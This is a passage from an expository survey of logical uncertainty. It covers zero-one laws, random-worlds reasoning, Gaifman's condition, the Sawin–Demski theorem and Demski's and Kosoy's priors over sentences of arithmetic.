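When all the weights are zero, every world is equally likely, and the probability of a sentence is the fraction of worlds in which it is true. In a domain of n objects, the sentence "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)" has probability (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ⁿ, because each x has no such y with probability 2⁻ⁿ, independently of the others. This is 0.67 for three objects and 0.99 for ten. The probability tends to 1 because the chance that a given x has no such y shrinks much faster than the number of objects grows. The probability of "for every x, R(x, x)" is 2⁻ⁿ, which tends to 0.

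Every first-order sentence about relations behaves like one of these two. According to *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (2023), Yuri Glebskii announced this zero-one law at a Moscow congress in 1966 and published a proof with three of his students in 1969. Few people in the West noticed, and Ronald Fagin found the law independently. Rudolf Carnap had already proved a version for languages with properties but no relations.

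The proof in Fagin (1976), in *Probabilities on Finite Models*, uses a list of axioms, T, that Gaifman had studied. Each axiom takes some number m of objects and a complete description of how a further object might relate to them and to itself, and asserts that such an object exists. The argument has three steps:

1. Each axiom tends to probability 1. With one relation R, a description consists of 2m + 1 yes-or-no facts, so a given object fits it with probability 2^−(2m+1). There are at most nᵐ ways to choose the m objects and n − m candidates for the further one, so the axiom fails with probability at most nᵐ(1 − 2^−(2m+1))^(n−m). For m = 1 and n = 100, this bound is about 0.0002.
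2. T settles every sentence. It has no finite models, and one can match the objects of any two countable models one by one so that all their relations agree. It follows that T proves or refutes each sentence of the language.
3. A proof uses only finitely many axioms. If T proves a sentence, the sentence can fail only when one of those axioms fails, and the sum of their failure probabilities tends to 0. If T refutes the sentence, the same argument applies to its negation.

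The proof also shows how to compute the limit: search through the consequences of T until either the sentence or its negation turns up.

The law requires a language without names or functions. If c is a name, "c is P" has probability 1/2 at every domain size. Fagin gives another example, "F(x) ≠ x for every x", where F is a random function. In a domain of n elements, F(x) differs from x with probability 1 − 1/n for each x, so the sentence has probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which tends to 1/e, or about 0.37, as n grows.

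Adding a fixed linear order to a random relation causes a bigger problem, because some sentences then have no limiting probability, as *On what I do not understand (and have something to say)* recounts. Saharon Shelah proved a much weaker law, in which the difference between a sentence's probabilities at domain sizes n and n + 1 tends to 0 (*Very weak zero one law for random graphs with order* gives the proof for random graphs). But a sequence can change by ever smaller steps and never converge, as sin(ln n) does. With addition as well as order, even this law fails. On the domain from 0 to N, "the largest number is even" is true exactly when N is even, so its probability alternates between 1 and 0 as N increases.

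### Random worlds

A limit of 0 or 1 is not much use to an agent that wants odds, but conditioning on what the agent knows can restore intermediate values. In the 1990s, Fahiem Bacchus, Adam Grove, Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller built a theory of rational belief on this idea, called the random-worlds method. Suppose the agent knows that about 80% of people with jaundice have hepatitis, and that Eric has jaundice. The method takes all the worlds with n objects in which both facts hold, and calculates the fraction in which Eric has hepatitis. "About" allows a small tolerance, because exactly 80% is impossible unless the number of people with jaundice is a multiple of five. The fraction approaches 0.8 as n grows without bound and the tolerance then shrinks to zero.

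The limit may not exist when the agent's knowledge supports conflicting conclusions. Suppose that Quakers are usually pacifists, that Republicans usually aren't, and that Nixon is the only person who is both. The method interprets "usually" as a proportion within some tolerance of 100%. If the tolerances of the two rules are s and t, the probability that Nixon is a pacifist is close to t/(s + t) when both are small. It is 1/2 if the tolerances shrink together, but it tends to 1 if s shrinks much faster and to 0 if t shrinks much faster. Since the agent's knowledge doesn't specify how the tolerances compare, there is no limit. This seems reasonable, because the agent hasn't been told which rule is more reliable.

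Fagin's paper describes a more serious failure, in which a conditional probability has no limit as the number of objects, n, grows. Call two different objects partners if R holds between them in both directions. Suppose the agent knows that either every object has exactly one partner, or this becomes true when one object is left out. Given this knowledge, the probability that every object has exactly one partner is 1 if n is even and 0 if n is odd. Mark Liogonky, one of Glebskii's students, showed that no program can decide in general whether such a conditional probability has a limit.

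An agent that uses random worlds also can't learn statistics from a sample. If it has seen 100 ravens, 90 of them black, and has no other information about ravens' colour, it still assigns probability 1/2 to the next raven being black, because the colours of different ravens are independent when all worlds are equally likely.

### Markov logic with infinitely many objects

*Markov Logic in Infinite Domains* (Singla and Domingos, 2012) defines probabilities directly on an infinite domain, without taking limits over finite ones. The Markov logic expression for the probability of a world fails there, because a typical world makes infinitely many instances of the weighted formulas true and the sum in the exponent diverges. But changing one atom affects only the instances that contain it. If each atom appears in only finitely many instances, the odds for any finite group of atoms, given all the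 others, are still well defined. A Gibbs measure, a notion from statistical physics, is a probability distribution over infinite worlds that agrees with all of these conditional odds. It usually gives each individual world probability 0 and gives positive probability to sets of worlds, such as all those in which P(3) is true.

Singla and Domingos prove that at least one Gibbs measure exists if the network is locally finite, which means that each atom shares instances with only finitely many others. They show what can go wrong otherwise with the rule "each person is loved by exactly one person", giving it a weight that tends to infinity. Anna has infinitely many possible admirers, and each has probability 0 of being the one who loves her. The probability that anybody loves her is the sum of these probabilities, which is 0, but the rule requires it to be 1.

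Local finiteness is a severe restriction. It excludes "P(x) and Q", because Q appears in an instance with every P(x). It also excludes the rule that friends of smokers smoke, since "Anna smokes" appears with "y is Anna's friend" for every y. A rule like "if P(x) then P(x + 1)" is acceptable, because P(5) appears only with P(4) and P(6). Singla and Domingos also assume that "there is" ranges over a finite set, so the agent can't write a Π2 statement in its usual form.

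Even when a Gibbs measure exists, it may not be unique. Each instance containing an atom contributes the absolute value of the instance's weight times the number of other atoms in it. If these contributions add up to less than 2 for every atom, there is only one Gibbs measure. On an infinite grid where each cell tends to agree with its four neighbours, this guarantees uniqueness for weights below 1/2.

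For large weights, the grid has at least two Gibbs measures, one in which nearly all cells are true and another in which nearly all are false. If every cell is true and we make a patch of them false, every pair of neighbours along the edge of the patch disagrees. This makes the world less probable by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the edge, so large false patches are rare. The same holds with true and false swapped. (On a line, a patch of any length has only two ends, so a long patch lowers the probability no more than a short one, and the measure is unique.) Any weighted average of two Gibbs measures is also a Gibbs measure, so the local rules allow the probability that nearly all cells are true to be anything from 0 to 1.

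On a finite grid with no special treatment of its edges, symmetry makes "most cells are true" exactly as probable as "most cells are false". On the infinite grid, this even split corresponds to only one of the permitted measures. To choose among them, the agent needs an opinion about the grid as a whole, which no weight on neighbouring cells can provide.

Singla and Domingos also recover ordinary logic by giving every rule infinite weight. If the list of rules is locally finite, a measure that never violates a rule exists exactly when the rules are consistent. But this doesn't give the agent a way to test consistency, because locally finite rules can require tiles to cover an infinite quadrant with matching edges, and no program can decide for every set of tiles whether this is possible.

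### Arithmetic in all sufficiently large domains

PA has no finite model, but in 2001 the logician Marcin Mostowski proposed a way to do arithmetic with finite domains only. Each of his models consists of the numbers from 0 to N, with addition and multiplication cut off at N. A sentence counts as true if it holds in all sufficiently large models. An agent with the facts of arithmetic as hard constraints therefore gives such a sentence probability 1 from some N onwards.

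Goldbach's conjecture gets the right answer, because any counterexample would make it false in every segment large enough to contain that counterexample. The same is true of any universal statement phrased so that an instance counts only when the computation that checks it fits in the segment. Π2 statements can get the wrong answer. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes and the twin prime conjecture both have probability 0 for every N, so both count as false, even though Euclid's theorem is true.

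The agent can still approach the twin prime conjecture indirectly, through the sentence "the largest number is not the greater member of a pair of twin primes". If there are only finitely many such pairs, this sentence is true in all sufficiently large segments. If there are infinitely many, its truth value keeps changing as the segments grow. So deciding whether a sentence is true in Mostowski's sense is at least as hard as deciding claims of the form "there are only finitely many", and no program can even list the true sentences.

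Mostowski also showed that, for a given concept, a formula can classify each number correctly in all sufficiently large segments exactly when a program can classify each number by guessing and revising its guess only finitely many times. A program approaches computably approximable probabilities in a similar way, by revising its estimates.

Boris Trakhtenbrot had proved in 1950 that truth in every finite domain is also uncomputable. Given any program, one can write a sentence that has a finite model exactly when the program halts, because the model has to contain a record of the complete run. The negation of that sentence is true in every finite domain exactly when the program runs forever. A procedure that listed all the sentences true in every finite domain would therefore let us list all the programs that never halt, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies is impossible.

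Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a complete proof system for finite domains. By the completeness theorem for ordinary first-order logic, a sentence that is true in all domains, finite and infinite, has a proof that a search will eventually find. An agent that considers only finite domains to simplify its reasoning loses this guarantee. It can compute the probability of a sentence for each n, but no program can compute, for every sentence, how large an n it must try before concluding that the probability is always 0. By contrast, the zero-one law makes it decidable whether a sentence is true in almost all large domains. This doesn't settle whether a mathematical law has a counterexample, because a law can be true in almost all large domains and still have rare exceptions.

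### When a finite domain is a fair stand-in

For some questions, the size of the domain makes no difference. If the only weighted formula is P(x) with weight 2, any given object is P with probability 0.881, whether the domain has ten objects or ten million. Weitkämper describes work by Manfred Jaeger and Oliver Schulte on the networks that have this property for all quantifier-free statements about particular objects. The property holds only when each object interacts with a bounded number of others, which excludes many of the rules people use Markov logic to express.

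Over an infinite domain, a statement such as "f(1) is not 1" is true in infinitely many worlds, so the ordinary weighted count is undefined. But f(1) = 2 and f(1) = 3 satisfy the statement equally well, because it mentions neither 2 nor 3. *Weighted Model Counting With Function Symbols* (Belle, 2017) shows that an agent can check consistency by trying only the objects it has mentioned and one new one. This result applies to statements without quantifiers that compare the values of functions with named objects.

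Under the zero-one law, the probability of a quantified statement converges exponentially fast as the domain grows, so a moderately large domain often approximates the limit well. But under instance weighting, the probability of "all x are P" falls towards 0 as the domain grows, so the probability the agent assigns it mostly reflects how many objects the agent chose to consider.

In arithmetic, a counterexample in a finite domain disproves a general statement, but finding none is weaker evidence for the statement than the resulting probability suggests. Computers have verified Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10^18, so an agent whose numbers end there gives it probability 1, the same as it gives 2 + 2 = 4.

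## Can checking instances make a general law certain?

Goldbach's conjecture has infinitely many instances, so infinitely many will always remain unchecked. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it sees any evidence. It determines how much confirmed cases should raise the agent's confidence in such a law, and two simple priors give opposite answers.

### Two priors for a run of successes

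Suppose that each trial in an endless series either succeeds or fails. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of a success after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, this is 11/12. The probability that the next 1,000 trials all succeed is

11/12 × 12/13 × … × 1010/1011 = 11/1011,

or about 0.011, because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. For the next m trials it is 11/(m + 11), which tends to 0 as m grows. The law "every trial succeeds" therefore has probability 0. It had probability 0 from the start, and no finite run of successes can change that.

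Rudolf Carnap's mid-twentieth-century systems of inductive logic have the same problem. For two outcomes, Carnap generalised Laplace's rule to (s + λ/2)/(n + λ), where a larger λ makes the agent learn more slowly and λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule. The law has probability 0 for every positive λ. (With λ = 0, a single success makes the agent certain that every other trial will succeed, which is about as bad.) Carnap replied that we can do without the law. An engineer wants to know whether this bridge will stand, not whether every bridge of that design in the universe will, and 11/12 is a sensible probability for the next case. This is a fair answer for engineers, but a mathematician who uses a conjecture as a lemma may need all its cases at once.

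In the 1960s, Jaakko Hintikka proposed reserving some of the prior probability for general laws. In a very simple prior of this kind, the law has probability 0.01, and with probability 0.99 each trial is the toss of a fair coin. Ten successes are certain under the law and have probability 1/1024 under the coin, so by Bayes' theorem they raise the law's probability to

0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/1024) ≈ 0.91.

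After 20 successes it is 0.9999. A prior closer to Hintikka's own systems assigns probability 1/3 to each of three cases, "all succeed", "all fail" and "both outcomes occur", and uses Laplace's rule within the third case. After ten successes, the three priors compare as follows.

| Prior | Next trial succeeds | Next 1,000 all succeed | The law is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0.917 | 0.011 | 0 |
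| 0.01 on the law, otherwise a fair coin | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| 1/3 on each of three cases | 0.993 | 0.918 | 0.917 |

The priors give similar probabilities for the next trial, but their probabilities for the next 1,000 trials differ by a factor of more than 80. An agent's short-term predictions are therefore weak evidence of how it treats general laws.

A prior can easily give positive probability to one law, but no computable prior can do so for every law that a program can state. Given any computable prior, we can write a program that estimates, at each step, the probability of a success given the sequence so far, and outputs the less probable result. If all earlier trials have matched the program's output, the next one matches with probability at most, say, 0.6, allowing for small errors in the estimates. The first n trials therefore all match with probability at most 0.6ⁿ, so the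 law that every trial matches has probability 0. Hilary Putnam used this kind of argument against Carnap in 1963. Gaifman and Snir extend it to every prior that a formula of arithmetic can define, computable or not.

### Gaifman's condition

Let p be the prior probability of "for every x, φ(x)", and let qₙ be the prior probability that the first n instances are all true. Since the law implies its instances, checking n of them raises its probability from p to p/qₙ. As n grows, qₙ can only fall, and it approaches a limit q that is at least p. If p is positive, the law's probability therefore tends to 1 exactly when q = p. This equation is Gaifman's condition:

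P(for every x, φ(x)) = lim (n → ∞) P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n − 1)).

If q is greater than p, the difference is the probability that every instance φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … is true while the law is false. Nonstandard models of PA make this possible. An example is the earlier agent that gives Con(PA) a probability of 0.9. If PA is consistent, PA proves every instance of Con(PA), so q = 1. However many instances the agent checks, its probability for Con(PA) stays at 0.9.

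Gaifman and Snir impose the condition on all sentences about an endless series of observations. The probabilities of finite combinations of observations then determine the probability of every other sentence, however many quantifiers it has. Gaifman and Snir also prove that if an agent makes a series of tests that would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds, then, with prior probability 1, its probability for each sentence tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. If two agents give probability 0 to the same sets of worlds, their probabilities for all sentences also converge to each other in the long run, again with probability 1.

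The theorem does not cover every data sequence. Gong and colleagues (2021), who trace this type of result to Joseph Doob, note that it excludes a set of sequences with probability 0. For example, suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to "all even-numbered bits are 0 and the odd ones are random" and 1/2 to "all odd-numbered bits are 0 and the even ones are random", and then sees nothing but zeros. The law "all even-numbered bits are 0" is true, but the agent's probability for it alternates between 1/3 and 1/2 forever, because each zero in an even position supports the first hypothesis and each zero in an odd position supports the second. If the agent had looked only at the even-numbered bits, its probability would have tended to 1. The theorem allows this failure because the agent gave probability 0 to an endless run of zeros, so the guarantee is relative to the agent's own probabilities.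 Gaifman and Snir accept this, and compare their results to the law of large numbers, whose guarantee is also relative to a probability distribution.

### In arithmetic, the condition amounts to knowing the truth

For sentences of pure arithmetic, Gaifman's condition has a drastic effect. Suppose P is coherent with PA and satisfies the condition. An induction on the number of quantifiers shows that every true sentence has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0:

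1. PA proves or refutes every sentence without quantifiers, and it does so correctly, so the claim holds for these.
2. Every other sentence is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front. Suppose the claim holds for sentences with k quantifiers, and take "for every x, ψ(x)" with k + 1. If it is true, every ψ(n) is true and has probability 1. So does every finite conjunction of them, and the limit is 1.
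3. If it is false, some ψ(m) is false and has probability 0. Every conjunction that includes ψ(m) then has probability 0, and so does the limit.
4. "There is an x such that ψ(x)" is the negation of "for every x, not ψ(x)", so its probability also matches its truth value.

No program can approximate such a P, even if it can revise its estimates forever. Suppose a program M produced estimates Mₙ(φ) that converged to P(φ) for every sentence φ. Then φ would be true exactly when, after some stage n, all the estimates for φ stay above 1/2. Because M is a program, a formula of arithmetic can express this condition, so truth in arithmetic would be definable in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

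*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) examines what an inductive logic would have to give up to avoid this result. It first considers Gaifman's condition, but dropping it is not enough, because the condition follows from the other axioms if every possible world contains only the ordinary natural numbers, as in Gaifman and Snir's framework. An agent with computable probabilities must therefore allow worlds with nonstandard numbers or worlds that are logically impossible. The paper mentions the second option, though it brings back the difficulties that Elliott found in impossible worlds.

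### A prior that rules out as little as possible

An agent can learn a law from its instances only if the law starts with a positive probability, so a good prior should give positive probability to as many laws as it can. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) try to combine this requirement with Gaifman's condition. They work in higher-order logic, where quantifiers can range over properties and functions as well as objects. They trace the requirement to the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is 0. Anything that could happen should therefore have a positive probability.

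Their method is to put probabilities on interpretations (the possible worlds of higher-order logic) and then add these up to get the probabilities of sentences. It relies on what they call separating interpretations. In such an interpretation, a false general claim always has a counterexample that the language can name. We can build a suitable prior in three steps:

1. List all the sentences that are true in at least one separating interpretation.
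2. Choose one such interpretation for each sentence on the list.
3. Give probability 1/2 to the first interpretation chosen, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on, adding the values together if an interpretation appears more than once.

Every sentence on the list then has a positive probability. Gaifman's condition also holds, because in every chosen interpretation a law is true exactly when all its named instances are true. If a law on the list is true and the agent checks its instances one by one, the agent's probability for the law tends to 1.

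However, Hutter and colleagues show that a prior that meets Gaifman's condition cannot be fully non-dogmatic, meaning that it cannot give positive probability to every consistent sentence. For example, in a language whose only name is c, the sentence "c is P, but something is not P" is consistent. But "c is P" is the only instance the language can name, so Gaifman's condition makes "everything is P" equally probable, and the sentence has probability 0. Similarly, PA does not refute the negation of Con(PA), but an agent that accepts the axioms of PA and meets the condition has to give this negation probability 0, because any counterexample to Con(PA) would be a nonstandard number with no name.

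The prior is also impossible to compute. Once the language and axioms include arithmetic, the list in step 1 contains only true arithmetical sentences, and no program can produce it. Hutter and colleagues offer the prior as an ideal for reasoning systems to approximate but discuss approximation only briefly. The argument from Tarski's theorem shows that no approximation can converge to the right value for every sentence.

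More complex priors can be less dogmatic, but only up to a point. Gaifman and Snir show that for any prior definable in arithmetic, some more complex definable prior gives positive probability to a wider range of consistent sentences. They also describe a Π2 sentence to which every definable prior must give probability 0. It states that, in an endless series of coin tosses, toss n lands heads exactly when n is the code of a true sentence of arithmetic. The sentence is consistent, because some possible series of tosses fits this description. But if a prior gave it positive probability, then the probability of heads on toss ⌜φ⌝, given the sentence, would be 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false. If the prior were definable, arithmetical truth would therefore be definable in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

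### Believing every true universal law

So far, the condition has applied to sentences with any number of quantifiers. A more modest aim is to become certain only of the true Π1 statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture if it is true. Checking cases cannot raise coherent probabilities, because every true instance already has probability 1. But the estimates Mₙ that a program makes as it approximates those probabilities can rise. It seems reasonable to ask that these estimates tend to 1 for every true Π1 statement.

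Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up a theorem about this request in July 2013, after a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that works on agent foundations. According to the abstract in MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New report*, if probabilities converge to 1 on true Π1 statements and satisfy some plausible coherence properties, then some short true Π2 statements have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

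Two assumptions are enough to show how this happens:

- Mₙ(φ) tends to 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ.
- If Mₙ(φ) tends to 1, and PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then Mₙ(ψ) tends to 0.

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "for every k and m, there is an n greater than m such that Mₙ(⌜G⌝) < 1/k". The quoted condition means that the estimates for G keep coming arbitrarily close to 0. G is a Π2 statement, because a program can check the inequality for any given k, m and n.

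Suppose G is false. Then for some k and m, the sentence H, "for every n greater than m, Mₙ(⌜G⌝) ≥ 1/k", is true. H is a true Π1 statement, so its estimates tend to 1. PA proves that G and H are not both true, so the estimates for G tend to 0. But because H is true, they never fall below 1/k after stage m, which is a contradiction. So G is true, and the estimates for it fall below every positive number infinitely often. If they converge, they converge to 0.

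This failure is serious because G is only slightly longer than a description of the program M, so the error isn't limited to sentences too long to matter. Π2 statements also include many that a reasoner would care about, such as "this program halts on every input". Once an agent's probability for such a truth has settled at 0, conditioning on new evidence can't raise it.

### Why full coherence makes it impossible

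That argument does not require the estimates for every sentence to converge. If they do converge, and the limits P(φ) are coherent with PA, then P cannot give probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence.

To see this, call a stage m stable for a sentence if no later estimate for that sentence differs from the estimate at m by more than 1/4. Let δ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "at the first stable stage for δ, the estimate for δ is below 1/2". Since the estimates converge, there is a first stable stage, m. The claim that m is stable is a true Π1 sentence, so by assumption it has probability 1. Each earlier stage has a later estimate that differs by more than 1/4, and PA can verify that by computation. PA can also compute the estimate for δ at stage m. P is therefore certain of all the facts that determine whether δ is true, and there are two cases:

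- If the estimate at stage m is below 1/2, δ is true and P(δ) = 1. But the later estimates stay within 1/4 of the one at m, so their limit is below 3/4.
- If the estimate at stage m is at least 1/2, δ is false and P(δ) = 0. But the limit of the estimates is at least 1/4.

Both cases are contradictory. So restricting Gaifman's condition to Π1 statements does not make it computably approximable.

Robert Jeroslow had proved a similar theorem in 1975 for theories that accept or reject sentences outright. Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* presents it as a limit on learning by trial and error. In Jeroslow's "experimental logics", a program may accept a sentence, withdraw it when its justification fails, and accept it again later. The logic is convergent if it eventually accepts for good every sentence that it keeps accepting. Jeroslow showed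 that if a convergent experimental logic is consistent, contains PA and is closed under logical deduction, it fails to prove some true Π1 sentence. Godziszewski adds that a program of this kind can't learn the theory formed by adding to PA every Π1 sentence that PA leaves undecided. These sentences are all true, so accepting them is never a mistake, but it is difficult to tell which sentences they are.

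### What later methods give up

No method can assign probabilities that are coherent with PA, computably approximable and equal to 1 for every true universal law. An agent might want all three properties, but each method has to drop at least one.

Hutter and colleagues drop approximability, and the finite-domain methods drop PA. Demski's prior over theories and logical induction keep coherence and approximability in the limit but give up certainty about true laws, so neither satisfies Gaifman's condition. Estimates that satisfy only the two assumptions in the argument about G still give true laws high probability, but they either fail to converge for some sentences or converge to incoherent limits.

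Non-dogmatism by itself also rules out certainty about some true laws. PA does not refute the negation of Con(PA), so a non-dogmatic agent gives that negation a positive probability, and its probability for Con(PA) stays below 1 forever. The agent needs this slight doubt to be able to recover from any mistake about an undecided sentence. Slight doubt seems better than giving a true Π2 statement probability 0, which would lead the agent to accept a bet against it at any odds. An agent that gives a true law probability 0.99 will usually act much as if it were certain.

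An agent can also aim for confidence in individual instances instead of the law. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* is a post on a condition called uniform coherence. One commenter on the post points out that if every instance φ(n) is true, the condition makes the probability of φ(n) tend to 1 as n grows, while the probability of the law may stay below 1 by a fixed amount. This requires more than eventually assigning each instance a probability near 1. An ordinary approximation scheme does that, but its estimate for φ(n) may still be low at stage n, however large n is. Uniform coherence rules this out. The result resembles Carnap's answer about the bridge, in that the agent can trust the next case while being less committed to all cases at once.

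### Computable credences and countable additivity

Gaifman's condition resembles countable additivity, a standard axiom of probability theory. Under this axiom, the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events occurs equals the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity requires this only for finitely many events. De Finetti thought finite additivity was enough, because he wanted to allow a fair lottery over all the natural numbers, in which each number has probability 0 but some number is certain to win.

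In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild argues that bounded agents have no such choice. He proves that on a countably generated algebra (a collection of events built up from a countable list), every finitely additive computable probability is also countably additive. His agents have unlimited time and memory, and their only limit is that they can't do anything a Turing machine can't. He concludes that mere finite additivity can't be a norm for real agents, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

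De Finetti's lottery shows how the proof works. A machine receives an endless stream of facts about a set of numbers and must output better and better approximations to the set's probability. Suppose the stream has so far shown that the set contains every number from 1 to m. The set's probability is 1 if it contains every number and 0 if it stops at m. The machine must produce its first approximation after a finite time, and whatever it outputs will be wrong for one of these two sets.

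The theorem depends heavily on this way of presenting events. Lopez-Wild requires codes that fit the order topology, in which a growing sequence of sets approaches its union, and he identifies the choice of topology as the point a critic might question. The choice matters because a program that receives finite descriptions of sets, such as "all numbers except 3 and 8", can easily compute a probability that is additive for finitely many sets but not for infinitely many. One example is defined only on sets that are finite or leave out finitely many numbers, and it gives the first kind probability 0 and the second kind probability 1. An agent that assigns probabilities to sentences always receives finite descriptions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

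Countable additivity does not guarantee Gaifman's condition either. The agent with P(Con(PA)) = 0.9 violates the condition, although its probability measure over the models of PA is countably additive. Countable additivity requires only that the event "all the ordinary instances are true" have probability 1, and Con(PA) is a stronger claim. The two requirements coincide only if every object in every possible world has a name.

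Being able to compute probabilities doesn't guarantee being able to update them on evidence either. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2010), by Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy, constructs two random quantities between 0 and 1 whose joint distribution a program can compute. The distribution of the first given the exact value of the second encodes the halting problem, so no program can compute it. This problem doesn't arise when an agent checks finitely many instances of a law, provided that those instances together have a positive prior probability. The updated probability is then a ratio of two numbers, and a program that can compute both numbers can compute the ratio.

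## Can a prior over theories learn from proofs?

Abram Demski's answer to the problem of choosing a prior is to build a whole theory out of random sentences. Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), describes a process with three steps:

1. Draw a sentence at random, by a method that favours short sentences. Write μ(φ) for the chance that a single draw produces φ. In the simplest version, this is proportional to 2^−ℓ for a sentence ℓ bits long.
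2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with all the sentences kept so far, and discard it otherwise.
3. Repeat forever.

The prior probability of φ is the chance that the process eventually keeps φ. Any consistent sentence could come up on the first draw, so each has positive probability, and the prior is non-dogmatic.

The prior is also coherent. If the kept sentences imply φ, no later sentence can rule φ out, so φ will eventually come up by chance and join the theory. If they imply neither φ nor not-φ, whichever comes up first joins the theory and excludes the other. The process therefore produces a complete, consistent theory, and choosing randomly among such theories always gives coherent probabilities.

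A small case shows how this favours general laws. Suppose the only sentences are P(1) to P(10), the law L that all ten objects are P, and the negations of these eleven, all equally likely on each draw. Let f(k) be the chance that L ends up true when k instances are still open and none has come out false. The next draw that matters is equally likely to be any of 2k + 2 sentences. L itself makes the law true, any of the k open instances leaves k − 1 open, and the rest make the law false. So

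f(k) = (1 + k·f(k − 1)) / (2k + 2), with f(0) = 1,

which gives f(k) = 1/(k + 1). The law about ten objects has probability 1/11, whereas ten independent coin tosses would give it 1/1024. In Demski's full prior, a law about infinitely many objects also starts with a positive probability, because its chance of coming up first depends on its length and not on how many instances it has.

Confirmed instances raise that probability, but not to 1, because the process may draw a law's negation early and still keep every instance of the law. Demski calls this undesirable in some cases, though the Sawin–Demski theorem shows that certainty about every true universal law would also have a drawback.

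### Why not the universal prior?

The preference for short sentences comes from Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, a standard tool for predicting sequences of bits. It gives each sequence the probability that a universal computer prints it when fed random bits. If we number all sentences and let the nth bit represent whether sentence n is true, nothing in the universal prior connects one sentence's bit with another's, so an agent that had accepted A would still give some probability to the negation of A. A proof search also may not find a theory's consequences in numerical order, while Solomonoff's programs must print their bits in that order.

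Demski conjectures that his prior predicts bits about as well as a variant of the universal prior that lets programs fill in bits in any order. Each prior would need at most a constant multiple of the evidence that the other needs to reach the same conclusion.

### Sampling theories when consistency is undecidable

No program can carry out step 2, because no program can decide whether a set of sentences is consistent. A program can only search for a contradiction and give up after a while. To estimate the probability of A, Demski's program draws sentences until it reaches A or not-A. After each draw, it spends a time t looking for a contradiction among the sentences it has kept. If it finds one, it drops the latest sentence. When the run ends, it records whether A or not-A came up, increases t, and starts again with an empty theory.

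The fraction of runs that end in A converges to the true prior probability. Every contradiction has a proof of finite length, so the chance that a run overlooks one falls towards 0 as t grows, while the chance of building a consistent theory does not fall. Later runs eventually outnumber the early, faulty ones.

An agent that stops at some value of t is no longer logically omniscient. If a law's proof is too long for the agent to find, the agent treats the law like an unprovable one and judges it by how well it fits the known instances. Demski expects the law's probability to rise as instances accumulate, but says one can't make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

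PA poses a further difficulty, because it has infinitely many induction axioms and each draw adds only one sentence. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version of the process, by Demski, Benja Fallenstein and Scott Garrabrant, which draws programs that print lists of sentences. One program can print all the axioms of PA, so together they get a positive probability.

### Fair coins for every sentence

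A simpler idea is to fix a finite set S of sentences, assign each one "true" or "false" at random, and throw out the assignments that lead to a contradiction. Because S is finite, this method doesn't need to favour short sentences. But the resulting probabilities depend heavily on S.

Suppose S contains a sentence A and the ten sentences "A and B₁" through "A and B₁₀", but not the B sentences themselves. If A is true, the ten conjunctions can be true or false in 1,024 ways. If A is false, all ten are false. A therefore has probability 1024/1025, or about 0.999, without any evidence for it. If the ten sentences are instead "A or B₁" through "A or B₁₀", the same count gives A a probability of about 0.001. Adding ever longer runs of the two kinds in turn can make the probability of A swing back and forth forever. In Demski's process, long sentences rarely come up before short ones, so adding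 ever longer sentences makes less and less difference.

Fallenstein proposed a prior of this kind in which S contains every sentence of PA below some enormous length, and the agent throws out an assignment only if one of the first N theorems of PA rules it out, for some fixed N. In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, Kosoy, who arrived at essentially the same idea independently, avoids the choice of S by including every sentence of the language. Toss a fair coin for each of them, and let P₀ be the resulting probability distribution over truth assignments. Then choose a depth D, and define

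P_D(φ) = P₀(φ is true, given that the assignment contains no contradiction of length D or less).

The length of a contradiction is its total number of symbols. Conditioning is like tossing all the coins again whenever a short contradiction appears. Only finitely many sentences are short enough to matter, so P_D is computable. Once D is large enough, P_D(φ) is 1 if PA proves φ and 0 if PA refutes it. Any sentence longer than D has probability 1/2, even a very long conjunction like "0 = 0 and 0 = 0 and …".

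Nobody in the discussion under Kosoy's post could prove whether P_D(φ) converges when φ is undecidable. Demski argued that it does not. Suppose X has probability 1/2 and Y is a sentence that has not yet appeared in any contradiction. Y, "Y implies X" and not-X cannot all be true. Ruling out this combination removes a quarter of the assignments in which X is false and none in which X is true, so the probability of X jumps to 0.5/0.875, or about 0.57. There is always another unused Y, so Demski expected such jumps to continue forever.

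Kosoy replied that the argument would also apply to cases where its conclusion is false. If no axiom mentions X, each consistent assignment with X true has a counterpart with X false, so the probability of X should stay near 1/2 at every depth. The contradictions that raise this probability are matched by others that lower it, such as the one between Y, "Y implies not-X" and X. The reply seems right for that case, but it leaves open what happens to the probability of a sentence like Con(PA), which has no such symmetry.

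One commenter proposed a process that certainly converges. It goes through the sentences in order of length, tosses a coin to label each one true or false, and searches for longer and longer contradictions. When it finds one, it reverses the label of whichever sentence in the contradiction comes last in the list. The earliest sentences settle first, then the ones after them, and the limit is a complete, consistent theory.

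### Consistency among the sentences in mind

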